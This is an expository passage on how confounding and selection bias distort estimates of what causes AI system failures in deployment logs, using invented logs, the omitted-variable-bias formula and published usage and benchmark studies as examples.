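# Confounding and selection bias in estimates of AI failure causes from deployment logs

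## What does it mean to estimate the effect of a condition on AI failures?

A deployment log is a developer's or operator's record of real requests to an AI system. It includes the requests, the system's responses, and data such as the time, the user, the model version and any tools called. Developers and risk analysts search these logs for the causes of failures. A failure is an output that misses a stated standard, as judged by a named procedure. They look in particular at conditions, which are features of a request or its setting, such as input length, domain or tool use. Suppose an analyst finds that requests with long inputs fail more often than requests with short ones. Would shortening the inputs reduce failures?

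An association between long inputs and failures in deployment logs does not by itself show that length causes failures, because nobody assigned the long inputs at random. People attach long documents to particular jobs, which may be hard for other reasons. Users who write long requests may differ from other users in ways that affect failure rates. The logs also leave out tasks that people never bring to the system.

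Logs also vary in what they record. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, using two public collections of conversations. WildChat includes the exact model version and sampling settings for each message. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier and omits the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), even though users could change it. Logs usually don't record failure or difficulty, so someone has to judge both afterwards.

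The simplest calculation on such a log, the crude estimate, subtracts one failure rate from another. A regression of failure on conditions compares requests that agree on other recorded features. Its common logistic form writes the log-odds of failure as a sum, with one coefficient for each feature. The coefficient on "long input" is the difference in log-odds between long and short requests whose other features in the model are equal. For its March report on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) ran a similar regression in which the outcome was success, as judged by Claude. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when model, use case and country were also held fixed. All three figures can correctly summarize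 the log without showing whether six months of practice makes a person better at using Claude. Anthropic points out that early adopters selected themselves, and that people who signed up and then gave up are missing from the data.

### Forecasting failures and preventing them

In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) distinguish prediction from counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would happen if the world were different. In their example, a previous hospital stay helps predict which heart failure patients will die, but that doesn't mean that refusing to admit patients would save lives.

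An operator needs only stable associations, whatever their cause, to predict how many failures will occur next month if people keep using the system as they do now. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study in which participants judged their own conversations with language models, found a failure rate of 30.0% in conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% in single exchanges. A follow-up is therefore a useful flag for review. But the difference doesn't show that forbidding follow-ups would reduce failures, since a poor first answer is a common reason to write again.

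Forecasts of this sort can be good. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) used fixed features of the task to predict whether coding agents would succeed, and reached an AUC of 0.863. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. Some of those features came from the reference solution, which an operator would not have for a new request.

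A predictor with a high score may also be useful for one decision and useless for another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate scores 0.900 across the twenty runs, but exactly 0.500 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same number. On the paper's full data, a predictor with perfect knowledge of task difficulty scored 0.945 overall and stayed at chance within tasks. Its predictions are good enough for deciding which tasks deserve more computing power, but they don't help in deciding which run to stop.

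An operator who plans to change a condition needs to know the causal effect of the change. Capping input length, for example, would alter the pattern of use that the forecast relied on, so the operator has to estimate what the cap would do to requests that would otherwise have been long. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) stresses that predictive accuracy does not identify such an effect.

### The effect for a single request

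Take one request, and imagine it with the condition set on and with the condition set off, the task and the user staying the same. Most AI systems sample their outputs with some randomness, so the same request may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Each setting therefore has a probability of failure:

p1 = P(failure if the condition is set on)

p0 = P(failure if the condition is set off)

The effect of the condition on this request is p1 − p0. Statisticians call the results that would follow under the two settings potential outcomes. The log holds only one of them, because the input was either long or short when the user sent it. (A developer can often run the request again with the condition changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient; randomized perturbation tests build on this.)

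An analyst can at best use a log to estimate an average of p1 − p0 over many requests, and that average depends on which requests are included. The estimand is the exact quantity to be estimated, including the set of requests it covers. For a plan to shorten long inputs, the relevant average is over the requests that had long inputs. It may differ from the average over all requests because the effect can vary between requests. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put extra text in front of mathematical problems and found that accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems and barely changed on easy ones.

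The crude estimate is a different quantity, P(failure | on) − P(failure | off), where the bar means "among logged requests with the condition on" or "off". The failure rate among long requests is their average p1, and the failure rate among short requests is their average p0. Adding and subtracting the average p0 of the long requests gives

P(failure | on) − P(failure | off) = (average of p1 − p0 among "on" requests) + (average p0 among "on" requests − average p0 among "off" requests).

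The first bracket is the effect the operator wants to estimate. The second is the baseline gap, which is how much more often the long requests would fail than the short ones if every input were short. Shortening the inputs doesn't remove this gap. The gap is positive when long inputs come mainly with hard tasks, and the crude estimate then overstates how much shortening would reduce failures. If the gap is negative, the crude estimate is too low and can even have the wrong sign.

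### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal diagram represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Five points are enough for the long-input question: task difficulty, the user, the condition, failure, and inclusion in the log. We want to estimate the effect represented by the arrow from the condition to failure. Difficulty has an arrow to the condition, because larger tasks tend to come with longer documents, and another to failure. Anthropic found that, in real use, Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The user also has arrows to both the condition and failure, since an experienced user may trim the input and phrase the request better. Difficulty, the user and the condition have arrows to inclusion, because people decide which tasks to bring to the system. Failure also has an arrow to inclusion if the operator keeps some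 records because something went wrong.

A confounder is a cause of failure that also influences whether the condition is present. Difficulty is the obvious confounder here, and an analyst who leaves it out will attribute to length some of the failures that difficulty caused. Others are easy to overlook. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office email and related work, compares pass rates for scenarios with and without various features, and warns that the type of task and the tools available can confound these comparisons.

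A mediator is a variable through which the condition acts on failure. Reasoning length may be a mediator for input length. In *Reasoning Shift*, a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of distracting text could cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and larger prompts cut it by 50%. If shorter reasoning leads to more mistakes, then long inputs cause some failures by shortening the reasoning. An analyst who compares long and short inputs at equal reasoning length leaves out this effect, and so underestimates how many failures the operator would prevent by shortening inputs.

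A collider is a variable influenced by two others. Those two become misleadingly associated when one looks only at cases with a given value of the collider. Inclusion in the log is a collider. Anthropic notes that users bring Claude tasks they are more confident will work. Suppose people hold back tasks that are both long and hard. The long requests in the log will then be easier on average than the short ones, even if length and difficulty are unrelated among all the tasks people have, so long inputs will look safer than they are. This is a form of selection bias, because requests are in the analysis for reasons related to both the condition and failure.

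One variable can have more than one of these roles. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of smoking in pregnancy and infant death in which birthweight is associated with both, and smoking lowers birthweight. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, probably because an underweight baby of a non-smoker is more likely to be small for a more serious reason. A procedure that chooses which variables to adjust for by their associations may well choose birthweight. The analyst cannot detect this mistake from the data alone. They have to know which variables affect which, and no measure computed from the log will confirm that their causal diagram is right.

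### Three requirements

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) lists three assumptions for inferring a causal effect from observational data: exchangeability (no unmeasured confounding), positivity (overlap), and consistency (a well-defined condition).

No unmeasured confounding means that, among requests with the same measured features, those with the condition and those without it would have had the same outcomes on average if the condition had been present for both groups or absent for both. Kireyev writes this as {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X, where Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes with and without the condition, T marks whether the condition was present, X stands for the measured features, and ⊥ means "is independent of". A log cannot prove this assumption, because the assumption concerns outcomes that never happened and may be false due to features that nobody recorded.

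Overlap means that every kind of request in the analysis occurs both with and without the condition, or 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1. A request to summarise a whole novel always has a long input if the user supplies the text, so the log has no short versions to compare it with. A regression will still return a coefficient, by extrapolating from other requests.

Epidemiologists have argued over the third requirement in the case of obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of a lower body weight on mortality is ill-defined until someone specifies how the weight is lost, since exercise and liposuction may have different consequences. Critics reply that this rule would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity, high blood pressure or an inherited gene as causes. Hernán and Taubman's rule seems the better guide for an operator deciding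 what to change, because an operator always has to choose a particular change.

A "long" input can mean that it contains padding, that it contains more relevant evidence, or that the user has set a bigger task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered performance by 13.9% to 85% even when models could retrieve everything relevant. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) measured three other properties of 6,550 questions about long documents: evidence scope (the share of the document that the supporting evidence takes up), how widely the evidence is scattered, and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. As documents grew, scores fell sharply when the evidence was scattered but held fairly steady when it was in one place.

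The length coefficient in Qin and colleagues' regression is hard to interpret. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length within a task was associated with a score 1.66 points lower, with the other properties held fixed. One of those properties, scope, is a proportion, so if it stays fixed while the document doubles in length, the amount of evidence doubles too. The 1.66-point difference therefore does not describe padding, which makes a document longer and its scope smaller. Qin and colleagues call their results conditional associations and claim no causal effect. An operator could shorten inputs by deleting irrelevant appendices, by cutting documents at a fixed length and losing evidence with the rest, or by asking users to submit one chapter at a time. There is no reason to expect the same p1 − p0 from all three.

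### A precedent in human reliability analysis

Engineers who estimate how often nuclear plant operators will err have worked on a similar problem for decades. Many of their methods multiply a task's base error probability by a number for each performance-shaping factor, such as stress, available time or the quality of procedures. The number is below one when circumstances are favourable. *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* (2022) credits the idea to Swain and notes that SPAR-H, a method widely used in the US nuclear industry, has eight such factors. In *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) estimated multipliers from 223 records of Korean control-room training, which they had analysed under a programme called HuREX. To deal with factors that occur together, they put more than two dozen features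 into a logistic regression and let an automatic procedure choose among them. Some results were absurd, such as a factor that multiplied the odds of an error seen only five times by 1.5 billion. Others were ambiguous. Steps that crews had to keep monitoring raised the odds that a supervisor would omit an instruction about 39-fold, but appeared to cut the odds of a wrong instruction by 94%. Kim and colleagues suggest that this apparent drop arose because a supervisor who omits an instruction cannot give a wrong one, or because many of the wrong instructions occurred in other steps that also involved a change of procedure. They concluded that the effects of their factors overlapped because the training sessions were not designed as experiments, and asked for data from sessions that were.

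Researchers have proposed other approaches for SACADA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database of simulator training. Azarm, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, matched actions on their most important circumstances and tested whether the error rate under two factors together differed from the rate under each factor. This can reveal that errors are more common when two factors occur together than when either occurs alone, but it does not show whether some third circumstance is responsible. Groth (2018), in *A framework for using SACADA to enhance the qualitative and quantitative basis*, counted 209 unsatisfactory performances among 26,153 records. She warned against drawing any conclusion about human performance from such totals, because they mix different contexts and some combinations of circumstances never occur in the data.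 She proposed causal Bayesian networks, which are causal diagrams with probabilities attached. She would at first draw the arrows from cognitive and systems science, and use the simulator records to update the probabilities.

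## How does task difficulty distort the estimate?

Hard tasks tend to come with long inputs, so comparing long inputs with short ones partly compares hard tasks with easy ones. The invented log below shows how much this can distort the estimate. It holds 10,000 requests, half with short inputs and half with long ones, and a reviewer has labelled every task easy or hard.

| Input and task | Requests | Failure rate | Failures |
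|---|---|---|---|
| Short, easy | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| Short, hard | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| **All short** | **5,000** | **7.2%** | **360** |
| Long, easy | 1,500 | 6% | 90 |
| Long, hard | 3,500 | 22% | 770 |
| **All long** | **5,000** | **17.2%** | **860** |

The crude estimate is 17.2 − 7.2 = 10 percentage points. But within each difficulty level, easy or hard, long inputs fail only 2 points more often than short ones. If the labels capture every relevant difference between the tasks, length adds 2 points. The other 8 are the baseline gap, because even with short inputs, the tasks in the long group would fail 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the short group.

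An operator who treated the crude estimate as a causal effect would expect to prevent 500 failures by shortening all 5,000 long inputs. The change would prevent only 100, leaving 760 failures among those requests. Without the difficulty labels, the operator would see only the two rows of totals, which would be the same if difficulty had no effect and length really did add 10 points to the failure rate.

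### The omitted-variable-bias formula

Econometricians have a formula for this error. Let F be 1 if a request fails and 0 otherwise, L be 1 if the input is long, and H be 1 if the task is hard. Suppose the failure rate follows a linear model:

F = β₀ + β₁L + β₂H + ε

Here β₁ is the effect of length, β₂ is the effect of difficulty, and ε is whatever else makes a request succeed or fail. An analyst who has no record of H can only regress F on L. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out, the coefficient on L then becomes

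β₁ + β₂ × δ

where δ is the slope from a further regression of H on L. The product β₂ × δ is the omitted-variable bias. L has only two values, so δ is simply the share of hard tasks among long requests minus their share among short ones. In the example β₂ is 16 points, because hard tasks fail 16 points more often than easy ones at either length. The imbalance δ is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The bias is 16 × 0.50 = 8 points, and adding the true 2 points gives the crude 10.

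If either β₂ or δ is zero, there is no bias. Difficulty can be the main cause of failure without biasing the estimate for length, as long as hard tasks are equally common among long and short requests. Setting length at random makes them equally common on average. A file format that people use mostly for long documents also does not bias the crude estimate if the format does not affect failure.

The formula gives the difference between the two regressions, but an analyst needs causal knowledge to choose between them. If H were a mediator, such as shortened reasoning, the formula would still hold, but β₂ × δ would be part of the effect of length, so the analyst should leave H out of the regression.

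Most analysts already adjust for some features, such as domain or language. The bias then depends on the imbalance in difficulty that remains between long and short requests after that adjustment, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula beyond simple linear models and explains how the measured features change the risk of bias. Features that explain much of the variation in failure leave less room for bias, but those that explain much of the variation in request length can increase it, because the estimate then relies on the variation in length that is left. Adding the file format to the regression could therefore increase the bias, since it removes some variation in length that is unrelated to difficulty, and hidden difficulty may explain a larger share of the rest.

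The formula applies to differences in failure rates and does not carry over directly to the odds ratios of a logistic regression. In the example, the crude odds ratio for long inputs is 2.68. A long input multiplies the odds of failure by 1.53 for easy tasks and by 1.13 for hard ones, although it raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points in both cases. An operator would therefore prevent the same number of failures by shortening 1,000 inputs of either kind, but an analyst who looked only at odds might conclude that length matters mainly for easy tasks.

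### When the bias runs the other way

The bias has the same sign as β₂ × δ, so it is negative when the omitted variable makes failure less likely and is more common among long inputs. User skill may be such a variable. Skilled users may write longer prompts because they state the goal, the format and the exceptions.

In another invented log, hard tasks are equally common among long and short inputs, and length again adds 2 points to the failure rate. Skilled users write 60% of the long inputs and 20% of the short ones, and their inputs fail 10 points less often than other users' inputs of the same length. The bias is −10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = −4 points. The crude estimate is 2 − 4 = −2 points, so long inputs appear to prevent failures when they actually cause some.

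Some indirect evidence supports this pattern. In Anthropic's March data, longer-standing users succeeded more often and also wrote prompts that take more schooling to understand. But a prompt can be sophisticated without being long, so the data make the pattern plausible but don't establish it.

Difficulty and skill probably both bias estimates from a real log, and the two biases can cancel. A crude estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a condition is harmless.

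### Prompt length and failure in practice

Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, studied prompt length and failure on 607 new mathematics problems. Experts wrote the problems, each with a whole-number answer and at least three steps of reasoning. Five AI models attempted every problem five times. GPT 5 failed 41.6% of the time and GPT 4.1 failed 86.0% of the time, with the other three in between. The Spearman correlation between a problem's word count and its average failure rate was 0.28. (Spearman's measure compares two rankings, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.)

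Cabrera and colleagues also fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each AI model its own baseline failure rate and its own sensitivity to length:

failure rate = β₀ + β₁ log(1 + words) + uₘ + vₘ log(1 + words) + ε

uₘ and vₘ are model m's departures from the average baseline and the average slope, respectively. The average slope β₁ was 0.118 (standard error 0.037). If the logarithm is natural, doubling a problem's length is associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

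Every model attempted every problem, so the association cannot have arisen from weaker models receiving the longer problems, as it could in a deployment log. But each problem had only one length, and the longer problems may have contained harder mathematics. Cabrera and colleagues name unmeasured difficulty as a limitation and call their results "descriptive rather than causal".

Their figures for the experts' written solutions support this caution. Solution length had a correlation of 0.32 with failure, slightly higher than the 0.28 for prompt length. The models never saw the solutions, so the length of a solution cannot have made them fail. The most likely explanation is that harder problems need longer solutions. Difficulty could also explain the correlation for prompt length, even if prompt length has no effect on failure.

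Cabrera and colleagues suggest that adding a term for each problem's hidden difficulty to the statistical model could separate difficulty from length. That seems too hopeful for their data. No problem appears at two lengths, so they would have to make an assumption about the unknown relation between hidden difficulty and length. Their other proposal, to write longer and shorter versions of a problem, would provide the missing comparison.

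The team tested each candidate problem on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking, and rejected or revised it if it did not make them fail. A short problem had to be hard to pass this screen, while a long one may have passed partly because of its length. If so, length and difficulty are less closely linked in this collection than in mathematics problems generally. Even as a correlation, the slope of 0.118 may not hold for ordinary requests.

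*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), which tested open-weight models on preparing survey data for research, found a much stronger association, with a correlation of −0.75 between prompt length and the share of a task that models completed. The study used prompt length as a proxy for task complexity, along with script length (−0.64) and the number of operations (−0.60). An analyst studying prompt length could read the −0.75 as evidence that long prompts cause failures, but it could also reflect the complexity of the tasks.

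### How strongly failure depends on the task

The effect of difficulty on failure, β₂, can be far larger than the 16 points in the example. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed 6,834 runs by 17 models on tasks that the benchmark's creators had sorted into three tiers of difficulty. The failure rates from easiest to hardest were 31.3%, 71.0% and 96.2%, a range of 65 points, so a small difference in difficulty between long and short requests is enough to distort the estimate. If the hardest tier's share were 5 points larger among long requests than among short ones, and the easiest tier's share 5 points smaller, the bias would be about 3 points, which is more than the effect of length in the running example.

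The same study's example of two programming tasks, both from the Django web framework, shows how difficulty alone can give a failure predictor a high AUC (which the study calls AUROC). The agent failed once on one task and nine times on the other, so the twenty runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. Each run's risk score is its task's failure rate:

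- In 81 pairs the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair the failure is on the easy task and the success on the hard one, so the score ranks them wrongly.
- In 18 pairs both runs are on the same task, so the scores tie.

Ties count half, so the AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.900. The general rule is

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

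where w is the proportion of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. It is 0.18 in the Django example. In the study's main collections it was below 0.07%, so comparisons between different tasks or models almost entirely determined the pooled figure. The pooled figure of 0.945 for perfect knowledge of task difficulty comes from 80,036 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent. The paper's abstract gives it as the maximum, but the paper also reports 0.974 for 67,074 runs by a single model.

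Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. On about 192,000 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the model's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. It had apparently learned to recognise hard problems. A condition in a deployment log can likewise predict failure because it is more common in hard tasks.

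However, these scores do not separate difficulty from prompt length. Repeated attempts at a benchmark task normally start from the same prompt, so the task's failure rate includes any failures caused by the prompt's length. Comparing attempts at one task removes the influence of difficulty, but it also removes all variation in prompt length. To estimate the effect of length, an analyst needs attempts at the same task with prompts of different lengths.

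An operator will also know much less about difficulty than these scores require. Most requests in a deployment log occur once, so the operator has no failure rate for the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the text of the software issue and the identity of the code repository, the pooled AUROC was only 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on the runs by a single model. Their predictor missed much of what made those tasks hard, and an adjustment based on similar features would probably miss it too.

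*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which assembled 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks, reports that the AUROC for predicting outcomes can be high even when the estimates of task difficulty are poor. It also suggests that some tasks are unexpectedly hard because they are impossible or because the grader is faulty. If difficulty is measured by failure rate, these tasks count as difficult, although a user would not consider them so.

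### Confounding by indication

Doctors often prescribe insulin late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* applies the term when whatever led a doctor to choose a drug, for instance how ill the patient was, also predicts the outcome. In intensive care, severity of illness alone can produce a spurious association between a treatment and the outcome, according to *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*.

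Users may pick a stronger model, switch on a reasoning mode (in which the model works through a problem at length before answering) or connect a search tool because they expect a task to be hard. A log can then show more failures with the stronger model or the tool even if both help.

Anthropic's March report describes when people used Opus, its most capable class of models at the time. Paying users of Claude.ai, the company's chat product, used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic also matched tasks to occupations and compared the share of Opus with the hourly wage of workers who do those tasks. For each additional $10 of hourly wage, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points on the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic suggests that people who run automated workflows may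 have more reason to switch between models.

Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June report that pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. The gap between computing and education could also arise because students are more careful about usage limits, as Anthropic points out. The wage figures show that people match models to types of work, but they probably understate how far people match models to difficulty, because hard and easy tasks within one occupation have the same wage.

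The June report found a weaker pattern for reasoning modes. Extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, was on in 34% of work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations and 31% in the worst-paid third. A difference of 3 points would cause little bias unless users also chose the mode for harder tasks within each occupation. Model use differed much more between products. Opus accounted for 54% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. An analyst who pooled these records to compare Opus with other models would largely be comparing programming with chat.

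The formula shows that a better model can easily have a higher crude failure rate. In the running example, hard tasks fail 16 points more often than easy ones. Suppose a stronger model lowered the failure rate by 3 points on every kind of task. Its crude failure rate would still be higher if the share of hard tasks among its requests exceeded the weaker model's by more than 19 points, since 16 × 0.19 is just over 3. An operator who relied on the crude rates would move work to the weaker model and cause more failures.

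Doctors also withhold treatments from patients they expect to respond badly, and users may likewise avoid conditions in which they expect the AI to fail. Someone who has seen Claude lose track of long documents may split a document up when the work is demanding, but paste in the whole text when little depends on the answer. Long inputs would then be more common in easier tasks and would seem less likely to cause failures than they are.

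In all these cases, the user acts on a judgement about the task that the log may not record. An analyst can compare Opus with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range class of models, on software development alone. This removes the difference between developers' and tutors' work, but bias remains if developers use Sonnet for routine edits and Opus for the bugs that look hardest.

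## How do users' choices and record-keeping decide which failures are seen?

Task difficulty can distort an estimate even when the log contains every task people have. Most logs contain far fewer, because people keep some tasks away from the system and operators drop or never collect some records. Either kind of omission can cause selection bias.

Suppose half of the hard tasks in the running example are familiar to the system and half are unfamiliar. Long inputs still add 2 points to the failure rate of each kind.

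| Hard tasks | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar | 32% | 34% |
| **Log if users bring every task** | **20%** | **22%** |
| **Log if users withhold long unfamiliar tasks** | **20%** | **10%** |

If users bring every task, the log contains the same 3,500 long hard requests and 770 failures as before. If they withhold the long unfamiliar ones, the log loses 1,750 of those requests and 595 of the failures. Among the hard tasks still logged, long inputs then fail half as often as short ones, so long inputs look protective even though they are harmful. Long hard requests fail less often than short ones once users withhold more than two in seven of the long unfamiliar tasks.

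Adjusting for difficulty makes the estimate less accurate in this example. Without the withheld tasks, 8.2% of long requests in the log fail, compared with 7.2% of short ones. This crude estimate of 1 point is close to the true effect of 2 points because confounding and selection bias nearly cancel. Comparing requests of equal difficulty gives +2 points for easy tasks and −10 for hard ones, an average of −4.5 over the long requests in the log.

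Setting input length at random would remove the confounding, but selection bias would remain if users saw the length before deciding whether to submit the task. With a label for familiarity, an analyst could recover the correct effect of 2 points among familiar hard tasks, but not the effect among unfamiliar ones, because the log has no long unfamiliar requests.

Selection can also hide the benefit of a repair. Suppose the operator shortens all long inputs, and users respond by bringing the unfamiliar tasks they used to withhold. Failures on unfamiliar tasks rise from 175 to 700, although each task is less likely to fail than it would have been with a long input. Anthropic similarly warns in its January 2026 report that users may bring harder versions of the same tasks to better models, so success rates in the log may not improve.

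### Who uses the system, and what counts as one record

The people and tasks in a log can change quickly. Anthropic reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on holiday, and new sign-ups had brought in more casual users. In the November data, Claude judged 78% of conversations about managing personal life successful, but 61% of those about software development. A shift from software development to managing personal life would raise the overall success rate even if the model stayed the same.

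Comparisons of failure rates between countries have a similar problem. Anthropic suggests that early adopters often have technical, high-value uses for Claude, and that these users still dominate in poorer countries where few people use it. An analyst may therefore be comparing specialists in one country with the general public in another.

Products also divide work into records differently. In Anthropic's January data, a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If a user gets a wrong answer and then a corrected one, the exchange may count as one success on Claude.ai but as a failure and a success on the API. An analyst who pooled the two products' data could mistake this difference for the effect of a condition more common in API use.

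### Success on long tasks: 2, 3.5 or 19 hours

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 2 hours on METR's software tasks. Anthropic estimated the same length from its November 2025 records, most of which came from that model, and found 3.5 hours in the API data and about 19 hours on Claude.ai.

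Anthropic obtained its figures by grouping requests into types of occupational task and fitting a straight line to success rate against estimated human time. Claude estimated the times and judged whether the tasks succeeded. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, so the line crosses 50% within the range of the data. On Claude.ai the decline was much slower, and the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation.

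Even the 3.5-hour figure depends on how requests are weighted. The average API record had an estimated human time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%. If both figures are means, a line fitted to individual records would pass through that point and drop to 50% before 1.7 hours. Fitting the line to task types instead gives rare types more influence than they have in actual use.

Anthropic offers three explanations for why horizons are longer in its data than in METR's. METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose their own and can avoid those they expect Claude to fail. Users can also split a large job into smaller steps. Finally, they can correct Claude during a conversation, which the single-response API records do not capture.

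Conversation may not explain the whole difference between 3.5 and 19 hours, because the two products also attract different tasks. Work accounted for 74% of API use and 46% of Claude.ai use. API customers look for tasks they can automate, while Claude.ai users may prefer tasks that benefit from several attempts. METR's tasks also differ from Anthropic's, which cover many occupations rather than only software engineering. The data therefore do not show how much selection, task splitting and correction each contribute to the gap. To separate them, an investigator would have to assign the same tasks to people with and without the chance to split the work or reply.

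The 19-hour figure may still fairly describe what people achieve on the tasks they choose, but it is little help in predicting how a new user would do when giving Claude a 19-hour task chosen by someone else.

### Learning what works, and leaving when it doesn't

Users bring different tasks as they gain experience, and some leave because of bad experiences. Both effects make it harder to interpret the 5-point gap in success that Anthropic found between longer-standing and newer users. The gap was 3 points with task fixed effects (comparisons within the same task) and 4 points with all the controls.

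The fall from 5 points to 3 suggests that people who have used Claude longer bring tasks on which it is more likely to succeed. The adjustment removes a bias if they always had such tasks, but it removes part of the benefit of experience if they learned which tasks to bring. Controlling for the model has the same problem if experienced users have learned when to choose Opus.

None of these controls accounts for the users who left. Suppose a group of new users all bring the same tasks. Half describe their work clearly and succeed 75% of the time, while the other half succeed 55% of the time, so the average is 65%. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are still using the system six months later, the remaining users will succeed 69% of the time. The average will have risen 4 points, although nobody has improved. Task fixed effects would not remove this increase, because the two halves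 differ in how often they succeed at the same tasks.

Anthropic claims only that its controls rule out simple versions of this survivorship bias, such as longer-standing users bringing different kinds of task, which is a fair reading of its regressions. A better test would follow everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later quit. If those who stayed were more successful in their first week than those who quit, at least part of the gap between longer-standing and newer users would come from less successful users leaving.

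User departures can distort the estimate for input length in the same way. If people stop using the system after it repeatedly fails on their long documents, the remaining long requests will come mainly from people whose long documents it handles well.

### Records that analysts never receive

Privacy rules and filters also remove records. Anthropic reports results for a country, or for a task within a country, only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts. It reports a cluster of similar requests only if the cluster has at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. These thresholds hide rare tasks, many of which may well be unfamiliar to the model.

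For its analysis of use by country, Anthropic also excluded conversations that were flagged as possible trust and safety violations or came through VPNs. It left out Wyoming and the Seychelles because abusive traffic made up a large share of their use. These exclusions are sensible for a study of economic activity, but a risk analyst using the same data to study when Claude assists with abuse would miss many of the relevant requests.

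Opt-outs could matter more for estimates of how input length affects failure. If law firms refuse to let an operator analyse their records, the log may lose many long, difficult contracts while keeping long but undemanding texts from other users. The operator can often count the accounts that opted out, but can't tell from that count how often their requests failed.

### Records that contain only failures

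Some collections contain only failures. In the original invented log, 860 of the 1,220 failures (70%) involved long inputs. This figure alone doesn't show whether long requests fail more often than short ones, because that depends on how many of all requests were long. Long requests fail more often if they make up half of the total, but if they made up 9,000 of the 10,000 requests, their failure rate would be 9.6%, compared with 36% for short ones.

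The number of recorded failures depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails, and how likely someone is to record a failure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, with the collisions that companies testing these cars in California must report to the state. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123. Allowing for delays of up to six months in media coverage did not produce a significant correlation either.

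The number of media-reported incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million autonomous miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the volume of incidents. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so their data don't establish this. Dividing by miles also doesn't correct for changes in what journalists choose to cover.

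When and where people use an AI system can also distort estimates of why it fails. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that crashes involving these automated vehicles happened at night and on expressways more often than other vehicles' crashes did. The study suggests that drivers may simply rely on the automation more in those settings.

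### How a sample of successes can help

An analyst with a file of failures can add a comparison group of successes. This is a case-control design, in which the failures are the cases and the successes are the controls. It gives the odds ratio for long inputs:

odds ratio = (long failures × short successes) / (short failures × long successes)

In the full invented log, the odds ratio is (860 × 4,640) / (360 × 4,140) = 2.68. If the operator keeps every failure but only a random tenth of the successes, the expected numbers of successes are 464 short and 414 long. The odds ratio is still 2.68, because the factor of one tenth appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

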